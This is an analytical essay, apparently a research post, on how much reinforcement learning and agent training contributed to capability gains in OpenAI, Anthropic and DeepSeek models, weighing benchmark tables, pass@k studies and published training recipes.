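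Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers some indirect support for an unchanged base model. It estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in February 2025, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. That smaller model could have been GPT-4o's base or a new base of similar size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* agrees about GPT-5 but relies on Epoch AI, and its author discloses having copy-edited the Epoch AI piece.

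OpenAI's o1 probably shares GPT-4o's base model, since it has the same knowledge cutoff and first appeared, as o1-preview, only four months after GPT-4o. There is little evidence that GPT-5 shares that base beyond SemiAnalysis's report.

### What OpenAI disclosed at each step

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that large-scale RL taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose smoothly with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI did not describe the training tasks or the grader. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers that RL taught o1 to search within its own reasoning, without a separate search program, but grants that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works. Most outsiders think the tasks were mainly mathematics and coding problems with checkable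 answers. That would put o1 at level 0 on the scale of agency, or level 1 wherever software ran the code it had written.

The pattern of o1's gains fits this picture. These are single-attempt scores, except for the Codeforces ratings:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
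| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest on questions where a model can work out the answer and smallest on those that mostly test knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if RL improved the model's reasoning but not its knowledge, although MMLU scores also had little room to improve. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum thinking time, so the gains in the table reflect both training and longer reasoning.

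The next step was deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shortly after a separate agent for operating a computer. It is a version of o3, which came out two months later. According to Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the team had seen RL on mathematics, science and coding carry over to other fields, and wondered what would happen if they trained a model directly on everyday tasks. They started with web browsing. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says the training used the same RL methods as o1, on tasks that needed a browser and Python. OpenAI's *Deep research* system card says a second model graded the responses against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, written rubrics. This is level 3 training. OpenAI appears to have kept its method and changed the tasks, much as Cheng and colleagues did when they applied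 ordinary GRPO to agents.

Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions, against 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for o3-mini at its high setting. But deep research had the web and Python, so its lead could come from better training, from looking things up, or from both. On GAIA, whose questions call for browsing and other tools, it averaged 67.4% on a single attempt, against a previous record of 63.6%. The earlier system may have used a more elaborate harness. OpenAI also had to block several websites because GAIA's answers had leaked online.

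OpenAI (2025) reported making two changes at once with o3 in April 2025. It increased both RL compute and inference-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude, and it used RL to teach the model to use tools and to judge when to use them. The training therefore mixed levels 2 and 3. For example, when asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 might search for utility data, write a forecast in Python and search again if something is missing. OpenAI did not say how much of the RL involved tools, and it published no version of o3 trained with the same compute on text alone. Patel and Kourabi suggest that mixing the two levels would have been hard to get right, because a model learns to use tools only on problems hard enough to need them, and overusing them makes its results worse.

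Level 4 came in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of o3 trained with RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). The model edits files in a repository, runs the tests and repeats until they pass. Because codex-1 started from o3, comparing the two is the closest thing to an ablation in the series. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, codex-1 scored about 72%, roughly three points above o3. OpenAI ran codex-1 at medium reasoning effort and o3 at high, so the extra training may have added more than three points. The score may also leave out much of what OpenAI wanted from that training, since a primary goal was cleaner patches that a human reviewer could merge immediately.

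The level of GPT-5's training is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says the company trained it to be "a true coding collaborator", and OpenAI's *GPT-5*, another version of the system card, says that its reasoning models learn to reason through RL. Neither statement specifies the training environments or how many steps the model took in them. Given how OpenAI had trained codex-1, GPT-5's training probably included level 4 tasks, but this is an inference. A month after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, which *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding".

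### Two thirds of the index gain came with o1

Epoch AI's September table gives GPT-4o 128.8 points on its Capabilities Index, o1 142.7, o3 147.1 and GPT-5 150.0. The whole rise is 21.2 points:

- GPT-4o to o1 added 13.9 points, about two thirds
- o1 to o3 added 4.4 points, about a fifth
- o3 to GPT-5 added 2.9 points, about a seventh

If o1's training involved no tools and everything OpenAI added afterwards was agentic, agentic RL would account for 7.3 points, or about a third of the 21.2-point rise. The true figure is probably lower, because o3 also had ten times as much RL compute as o1, some of which was presumably used on text-only problems, and because o3 and GPT-5 were trained on newer text. On the widest definition, which counts single-turn reasoning RL as agent training, agentic RL would account for nearly the whole rise.

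The estimate also assumes that the models share a base. If GPT-5 had a new one, some of the last 2.9 points should be credited to pretraining. Without GPT-5, o1 accounts for a larger share of the gain, 13.9 of the 18.3 points between GPT-4o and o3, or 76%. Most of the gain therefore came early whether or not GPT-5 had a new base. But if o1 had a new base, the largest step could not be credited to RL.

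The index also did not rise faster after OpenAI added tools to training. OpenAI's score rose 7.3 points in the eight months between o1's full release in December 2024 and GPT-5's in August 2025. That is 11 points a year, a little slower than the 14 a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier.

This is limited evidence for two reasons. Most of the benchmarks in the index aren't agent tasks, so learning to navigate a repository does little to raise a model's score. Equal steps on the index also need not be equal gains in ability, so GPT-5's 2.9 points may represent a larger or smaller improvement than 2.9 points near GPT-4o's score.

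### The same models on agent tasks

On measures of agentic work, the later models account for more of the gain. METR's figures here are from its original task suite, before METR enlarged it in January 2026.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | SWE-bench Verified | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | about 31% | about 9 minutes |
| o1 | 142.7 | about 49% | about 40 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 69.1% | about 90 minutes |
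| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 74.9% | 137 minutes |
| **Part of the rise after o1** | **34%** | **59%** | **76% of the minutes, 45% of the doublings** |

The largest single gain on SWE-bench Verified, 20 points, came with o3, the first of these four models that OpenAI says it trained to use tools. This could be because practice with tools matters more for repairing software than for answering exam questions, or because ten times more RL of any sort helps on harder problems.

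METR reports growth in doublings. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, o1 added 2.2 doublings, o3 added 1.2 and GPT-5 added 0.6, so o1 again accounts for more than half of the gain. Its share looks much smaller in minutes, at 31 of the 128 added. Agents did gain more from the later steps than the index suggests, but the difference is much smaller than the raw minutes imply.

o1's own result is awkward for anyone who thinks that agents need agentic RL. Its time horizon was more than four times GPT-4o's, and nothing OpenAI disclosed about its training involved tools. METR's tasks require a model to run commands and respond to what comes back, and o1 could apparently do much of this with whatever GPT-4o's earlier training had taught it, plus better reasoning. Either single-turn RL carries over to agent work to a considerable degree, or OpenAI gave o1 some training with tools and didn't mention it.

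The SWE-bench scores may not be fully comparable. CyberInsider reports the scores shown in the table for o3 and GPT-5, and the gap of under six points between them may partly reflect prompting. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with a prompt that told it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and noted that the same prompt had not helped o3. For both models, OpenAI left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. GPT-4o and o1 may have been tested with a different harness from the later models.

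### GPT-4.5: a larger base without the RL

While training its reasoning models, OpenAI also tried the older approach of a much larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning RL and used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company could not have trained the model on the software it had used for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token.

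GPT-4.5 knew more than smaller OpenAI models but reasoned less well. In OpenAI's launch figures, it solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 74.4% for o1 and 87.3% for o3-mini at its high setting. It came closer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.4% against 77.3% for o1 and 79.7% for o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 38%, well below o1. It led on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 62.5% against 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and regarded this as a disaster. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer platform in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

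Lockwood took GPT-4.5 as strong evidence against scaling laws, which predict that larger pretraining runs yield better models. tmychow disagrees. Meta's eight Llama 3 models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and appeared within eight months of one another, so most of the difference in their performance should come from compute. Extending their trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute gives roughly the scores that GPT-4.5 achieved, or slightly lower ones. This is a reasonable defence of scaling laws, but it is less convincing as a defence of GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had two years after GPT-4 to find more efficient training methods. A model that also benefited from those should have scored clearly above a trend based on compute alone.

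Cost better explains why OpenAI changed course. Epoch AI says that until recently most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and illustrates this with round figures of $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5. It estimates that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Using those figures, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pretraining. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining up to the performance of the $200 million model, though the saving varies with the benchmark. This advantage disappears once post-training costs about as much as pretraining, which is one reason Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger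 training runs.

GPT-4.5's rivals had reasoning RL and it did not, so comparing them tests RL at least as much as pretraining and doesn't show that the larger base was a poor investment. GPT-4o also lacked reasoning RL, and GPT-4.5 scored four times as high on AIME, 36.7% against 9.3%. RL on the smaller base raised GPT-4o's score eightfold, to o1's 74.4%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what RL on the larger base would have achieved. There is good reason to expect a strong result, because RL can only reinforce solutions that a model sometimes finds, and GPT-4.5 would have found them more often than GPT-4o.

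Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't try RL on GPT-4.5, at least for GPT-5, because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. RL requires many attempts, which are slow and take a lot of compute with a large model, and competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in coding. Transformer reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, likewise wrote on X that pretraining "isn't dead" and would matter again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out. OpenAI has not published such an experiment, and the same explanations could have been given if it had tried RL on GPT-4.5 and been disappointed.

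GPT-4.5 may also have contributed to its successors through distillation, which Epoch AI mentions as a complication in counting a model's training compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on GPT-4.5's outputs, some of GPT-5's gain came from the larger pretraining run, even if GPT-5's weights derive from GPT-4o. Outside analysts think GPT-5.5, in 2026, was the first released model in which OpenAI combined a base of roughly GPT-4.5's size with heavy RL.

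## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: better reasoning or longer reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 to reason better and also let it write far more before answering, so its lead over GPT-4o reflects both changes. Outsiders can try to separate their effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, because users can run the same weights with or without "extended thinking" and cap its length.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) and got a noticeably different answer.

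Both analyses compare 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older model had already been post-trained, so the comparison covers only what Anthropic added between the two releases. The tests are MATH level 5 (competition problems for high-school students), GPQA Diamond and a mock version of AIME. None of them requires tools, so they are at level 0 on the scale of agency. The comparison can show how the model's reasoning changed, but it doesn't address agent training.

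### Reading the gain off a line

Ord plots each score against the number of tokens the model wrote, with the tokens on a logarithmic axis. The results for 3.7 Sonnet at different reasoning lengths lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of length adds about the same number of points:

S(n) = a + b log n

The older model sits slightly below this line. If it scores s₀ with n₀ tokens, and 3.7 Sonnet reaches its best score with n₁ tokens, the total gain has two parts:

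- gain at equal length = S(n₀) − s₀
- gain from longer reasoning = S(n₁) − S(n₀) = b log(n₁/n₀)

On MATH level 5, the line passes 6 points above 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning up to 30 times as long adds another 28 points, or about 5.7 points for each of the roughly 4.9 doublings.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Part due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
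| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg measured the gain by how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one, which they estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute. For the Claude models, it was around ten times as much, with estimates from 1 to 100. They counted the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as the effect of training, and anything that extended thinking added as the effect of longer reasoning. Each accounted for roughly half the gain. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times each.

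The two estimates differ largely because 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg report this but still attribute the whole improvement to training. On Ord's line for MATH, that increase is 1 to 1.6 doublings, worth roughly 6 to 9 points. If those points count as training, its share rises from 18% on Ord's count to 34 to 44%, or 12 to 15 of the 34 points. That covers at least half of the distance to Ho and Berg's estimate. The rest may come from the change of units, since equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in compute. Ord's treatment is better here because a model that writes two to three times as much is already reasoning for longer.

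### What the split takes for granted

Neither analysis can confirm that the two models share a base model. Ho and Berg rely on Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. Ord argues that if Anthropic had also improved the pretraining, his conclusion would only be stronger, because some of the 6 points would come from that improvement and RL's gain at equal length would be even smaller. This is right about the 6 points, but a better-pretrained model might also gain more from each doubling of length, in which case part of the 28 points would come from pretraining too.

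A straight line is a less reliable assumption near the limits of the scale, because scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%. Ord concedes that an S-shaped curve is probably more accurate for mock AIME. Such a curve flattens near zero, so it would pass further above 3.5 Sonnet's low score, and more of the gain would be attributed to training. Ord reports that the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning, whichever S-shaped curve he fits.

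The result also depends on the choice of tests. On Epoch AI's broader index, the October version of 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16k thinking)* (2025) gives the newer model 138 with a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* (2025) gives it 139 with a cap of 64,000. Quadrupling the cap added one point. The model may not have used the extra tokens on many questions, so this is a poor measure of how much each token helps, but it suggests that thinking longer helps less in general than it does on mathematics tests.

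The most doubtful step in Ord's analysis is crediting the 28 points to inference. Anthropic trained 3.7 Sonnet to make good use of a long chain of thought, and Ord's chart has only one point for 3.5 Sonnet, at its usual length, so it doesn't show what the older model would have scored with 30 times as many tokens. If 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing from them, all 34 points required the new training. If it would have gained as much per doubling as 3.7 Sonnet, the training was responsible for only 6. In a later paper, Ord acknowledges that the gains from longer reasoning depend on training when he writes of RL "unlocking" them. His split is useful for questions about costs, because a laboratory pays for training once and for long answers every time, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come without RL.

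Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord, including his separate claim that RL is an inefficient use of computing power. It agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, partly because harder tasks need more steps, but points out that later models need fewer tokens for the same result. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The comparison doesn't show whether pretraining or RL made the reasoning shorter, since the models may differ in both. But a split measured on the first generation of reasoning models may not hold for later ones.

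### New ability or better odds

If 3.5 Sonnet could already solve the same problems now and then, RL may have made it more reliable without teaching it anything new. Researchers test for this with a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at each problem, which counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. With n attempts of which c are correct, the usual estimate is

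pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Which model ranks higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once (1 − 0.98^128), while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but still never solves the second, so it averages 50%.

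*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after single-turn RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

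Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses might explain this, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the original model solved 25 of the hardest problems and wrote at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same reversal appeared in code, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. The original models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's outputs beat its own base at every k, presumably because R1 supplied methods that the smaller model lacked.

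Users still have reason to care about pass@1, because one right answer among 128 is of little use to someone who can't pick it out. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with RL being extremely valuable in practice. It is evidence against only the stronger claim that RL gives models new reasoning methods.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) offer a mechanism for the narrowing. They pretrained small models on known mixtures of mathematical data, in which each source had a recognisable solution format, and then applied RL. Within the first pass over the training problems, a typical model settled on one format and almost stopped using the others. Its pass@1 rose and its pass@64 fell slightly. The chosen format was usually the most accurate one, but doubling the amount of one source in pretraining made RL settle on a worse format. RL on easy problems also improved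 results on harder ones, so the training did more than select a format.

Other researchers dispute that the limit is general. A 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues reports that RL extends what a model can solve if training runs for long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which generally moves from easier problems to harder ones. Either approach might work because practice on easier problems can raise the pass rate on a hard one above zero, which gives GRPO some successes to learn from.

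Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that SFT before RL can limit what RL adds. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to each copy, either directly or after SFT. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32, and the RL that followed slightly lowered it. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving few new ones to find through RL.

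If this held for large models, further RL on 3.5 Sonnet would belong to the narrowing case, because Anthropic had already put the model through post-training. But the result doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' findings. In their mathematics experiments, they applied RL directly to pretrained models, without SFT, and still found narrowing. The two results may be compatible because pretraining data can itself contain worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues deliberately included such solutions in pretraining, and they note that the makers of Qwen, the model family Yue and colleagues mostly used, haven't disclosed their synthetic mathematics data. The range of k may matter too, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and some of Yue and colleagues' reversals appeared only after more attempts.

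Bansal and colleagues' positive result is also fragile. Some runs on the earliest copies of the model didn't improve, and direct RL worked less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning data to pretraining made RL much more effective on those problems. A model four times as large gained no more from RL than the small one.

### When extra steps bring new information

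Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might escape the limit, since interacting with an environment can produce experience that a model could not generate alone. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this by varying the number of attempts, k, and the number of turns per attempt, T. Their hardest questions needed two searches in sequence. For instance, an agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. Making more attempts with one search each cannot replace the second search. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions and gave it a search tool over ten paragraphs per question.

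At one attempt, the trained model scored slightly worse than the original on these questions, at 33.5% against 36.3%. At 64 attempts it led by 81% to 77%. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that agentic RL expands ability. The evidence for this is weak, because the lead consists of five questions gained and one lost out of 100. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The fall in the single-attempt score is another reason for doubt, since RL is meant to raise it. Their comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. SFT on the same 200 questions reduced the 64-attempt score to 73%. RL solved nine questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed.

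Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger effects on four tasks: a navigation game, programming, calling software functions and querying databases. With enough turns, the trained agents led at every number of attempts. With few turns, the lead vanished. These are pass@8 scores for Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO:

| Task (maximum turns) | A quarter of the turns: before RL | After RL | All turns: before RL | After RL |
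|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation game (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Function calls (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

This experiment includes a measurement of the original model at the greater length, which Ord's data lacked. In programming, the score rises 25.0 points, from 34.0% to 59.0%. Extra turns alone give the original model 14.3 of those points, and RL adds the other 10.7. Ord counts the effect of training first, at the short length. Here, that method would attribute −4.8 points to RL and 29.8 to the extra turns, making RL appear harmful even though the agent can't reach 59.0% without it.

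RL's dependence on extra turns comes partly from how researchers usually train agents. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the programming score with a quarter of the turns rose from 29.2% to 38.1%, which is above the original model's score. The score with all turns also rose slightly.

In a comparison of single steps from the same position, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in the navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Agentic RL seems to have taught these models to recover from mistakes.

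Recovering from mistakes also blurs the distinction between ability and reliability that pass@k is meant to measure. Suppose an agent must complete all 200 steps of a task. If it has a 90% chance of completing each step, it will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so any feasible test would record the task as beyond the agent's ability. If learning to correct its mistakes raises its chance on each step to 99%, it will finish 13% of the time, even if the original model might have chosen every action it takes.

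## DeepSeek from R1 to V4: a published recipe that added agent training

The experiments on how agents recover from mistakes used small models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, and the company publishes enough about its training to show the order in which it added different kinds of RL. It trained R1 (January 2025) on single-turn problems and added about 85,000 agent tasks for V3.2 (December 2025). For V4 (2026), it ran RL on separate specialist models and then trained the final model to match them.

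### R1: a large gain in mathematics and a small one in software repair

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to V3's base model without any SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Software compared mathematical answers with a reference and ran programs against test cases. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each covering 32 questions with 16 attempts per question.

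R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of that came in a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens, so the gain again reflects both training and longer reasoning. The low starting figure also makes the effect of RL look larger, because it comes from a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions. The released V3, which had ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. The final R1 scored 79.8%, which is 41 points above V3 and 64 above the base model.

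R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of cleaned-up examples and ran RL. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples that included correct answers from the first round, and ran RL again. The RL problems included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs from GitHub. For each bug, the model received a description, the faulty code and a set of tests, and had to return code that passed the tests. As DeepSeek describes it, this is a single-shot patch task, which is level 1 on the scale of agency.

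R1 improved on V3 far more at programming contests than at software work. The Codeforces rating rose from 1,134 to 2,029, but the score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having done little RL on software tasks, which take so long to evaluate that they slow RL down. It expected to fix this in a later version, either by running evaluations in parallel with training or by rejection sampling, in which a laboratory keeps a model's successful attempts and fine-tunes on them. Rejection sampling is a form of imitation, so DeepSeek evidently didn't regard more RL as the only remedy.

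The explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't test it by training another version on more bugs. Results from R1's intermediate versions suggest that SFT mattered too. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified and only 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. V3 scored 49.6% on Aider. The test requires edits in a strict format, so much of the gap may be due to formatting. The largest single improvement on Aider, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came from adding software-engineering examples and other non-reasoning data to the SFT mix rather than from reasoning RL.

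R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, including the work on R1-Zero. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip, so R1 added about 5% to that total.

### How DeepSeek made agent tasks for V3.2

DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3.1-Terminus, a later version of V3. It first trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to introduce sparse attention, in which the model consults only the most relevant parts of a long text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this made long texts cheaper to process and kept benchmark scores about the same. Any large gain over V3.1-Terminus should therefore come from post-training.

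DeepSeek began that post-training by applying large-scale RL to separate copies of the model, producing specialists in six domains: mathematics, programming, logic, agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks. It then fine-tuned a single model on examples the specialists produced. That model performed slightly worse than the specialists until a final round of RL across all the domains closed the gap. DeepSeek therefore used agentic RL twice, first to train specialists and then to train the combined model.

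DeepSeek also had to get the model to reason and use tools in the same attempt. It had only separate examples of each, so it prompted the model to call tools while reasoning. The model succeeded occasionally, which was often enough for RL to reinforce the behavior. R1's approach would have discarded the model's reasoning after each tool call, making the model work through the whole problem again, so DeepSeek kept the reasoning instead.

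The agent tasks came in four kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Live web search | 3 |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code repositories | 4 |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | A notebook that runs code | 2 |
| General | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments | 3, judging by DeepSeek's example |

To create software-repair tasks, DeepSeek mined millions of GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them. An agent built on V3.2 installed each repository and got its tests running, and automating this set-up made the scale possible. DeepSeek kept a task only if the real fix passed the same kind of check as in the earlier bug-fix example.

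AI agents, not people, wrote the questions for the search tasks. One agent took an obscure person or thing from the web, researched it and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents, with different settings, tried to answer the question, and another checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and every other agent's was wrong, which removed easy questions.

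The general tasks are entirely synthetic. Given a theme such as travel planning, an agent collects data from the internet into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the solution. The solution may access the data only through the tools, not by reading the database directly. The agent then gradually makes the task harder, adding tools where necessary.

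In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. A program can check an itinerary quickly, but finding a valid one takes many queries. DeepSeek ran RL on the resulting tasks and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

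The tools in this example only look things up, and the grader checks only the itinerary. If this example is typical, only the software repairs, 29% of the tasks, trained the model to work in an environment that it was changing. Searches made up 59%. These are shares of tasks, not of computation, and a long repair may use far more computation than a search.

### Software repair improved most after R1

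The pattern of gains reversed between R1 and V3.2:

| Test | V3 | R1 | V3.2 | Part of the rise after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.9% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 11% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,386 | 29% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 82.4% | 47% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 73.1% | 77% |

This would fit single-turn RL improving reasoning and agent training then improving software repair, but the harness also changed. DeepSeek tested R1 with Agentless, a program that leads the model through fixed steps, and V3.2 with its own internal framework. V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in other harnesses, including Claude Code, so its score doesn't depend on one program. DeepSeek reports no score for R1 in those harnesses or for V3.2 in Agentless, so it's unclear how much of the 24-point gain came from changing harnesses.

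V3.2's score on SWE-bench Verified depends little on longer reasoning. It scored 72.1% with reasoning turned off, one point less than with it on. Reasoning mattered more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where it raised the score from 37.1% to 46.4%, and on MCP-Mark, a test of using tools to operate other software, where it raised the score from 26.5% to 38.0%. V3.2 seems to have learned to repair repositories without much reasoning. The most likely explanation is practice in repositories, though the skill could have come through the specialists' examples as well as through RL.

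The harness had a larger effect on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. V3.2 scored 51.4%, partly because more than a fifth of the cases exceeded its 128,000-token limit. When DeepSeek cleared the history of tool calls each time the context was nearly full, the same weights scored 67.6%. A reader who compared only published scores could mistake the 16-point gain for better training.

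DeepSeek also increased the RL budget for V3.2. It says post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, about twice the proportion for R1 if the two calculations are comparable. It credits this increase for V3.2's results on reasoning tests, and says scores improved consistently as RL continued. DeepSeek doesn't report how it split the budget between reasoning and agent tasks, so part of the improvement on agent tests could come from more RL on mathematics and code.

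DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, only on reasoning data and penalised long answers less than it did for V3.2. Speciale outscored V3.2 on AIME 2025, by 96.0% to 93.1%, and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,701, though it wrote nearly twice as many tokens on the Codeforces problems. Training on agent tasks was clearly not necessary for progress on tests of this kind. DeepSeek published no agent scores for Speciale, so its results don't show how far reasoning RL carries over to agent work in a large model.

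### RL on synthetic tasks compared with RL on code and search

DeepSeek did run an ablation on the synthetic general tasks. It took V3.2 after SFT, before the final RL stage, and applied RL on those tasks alone. It kept reasoning turned off, so longer reasoning could not explain the result. DeepSeek reports substantial improvements on three tests of tool use: MCP-Mark, the similar MCP-Universe, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It compared this model with V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 version whose agentic RL covered only code and search and brought no improvement on the three tests.

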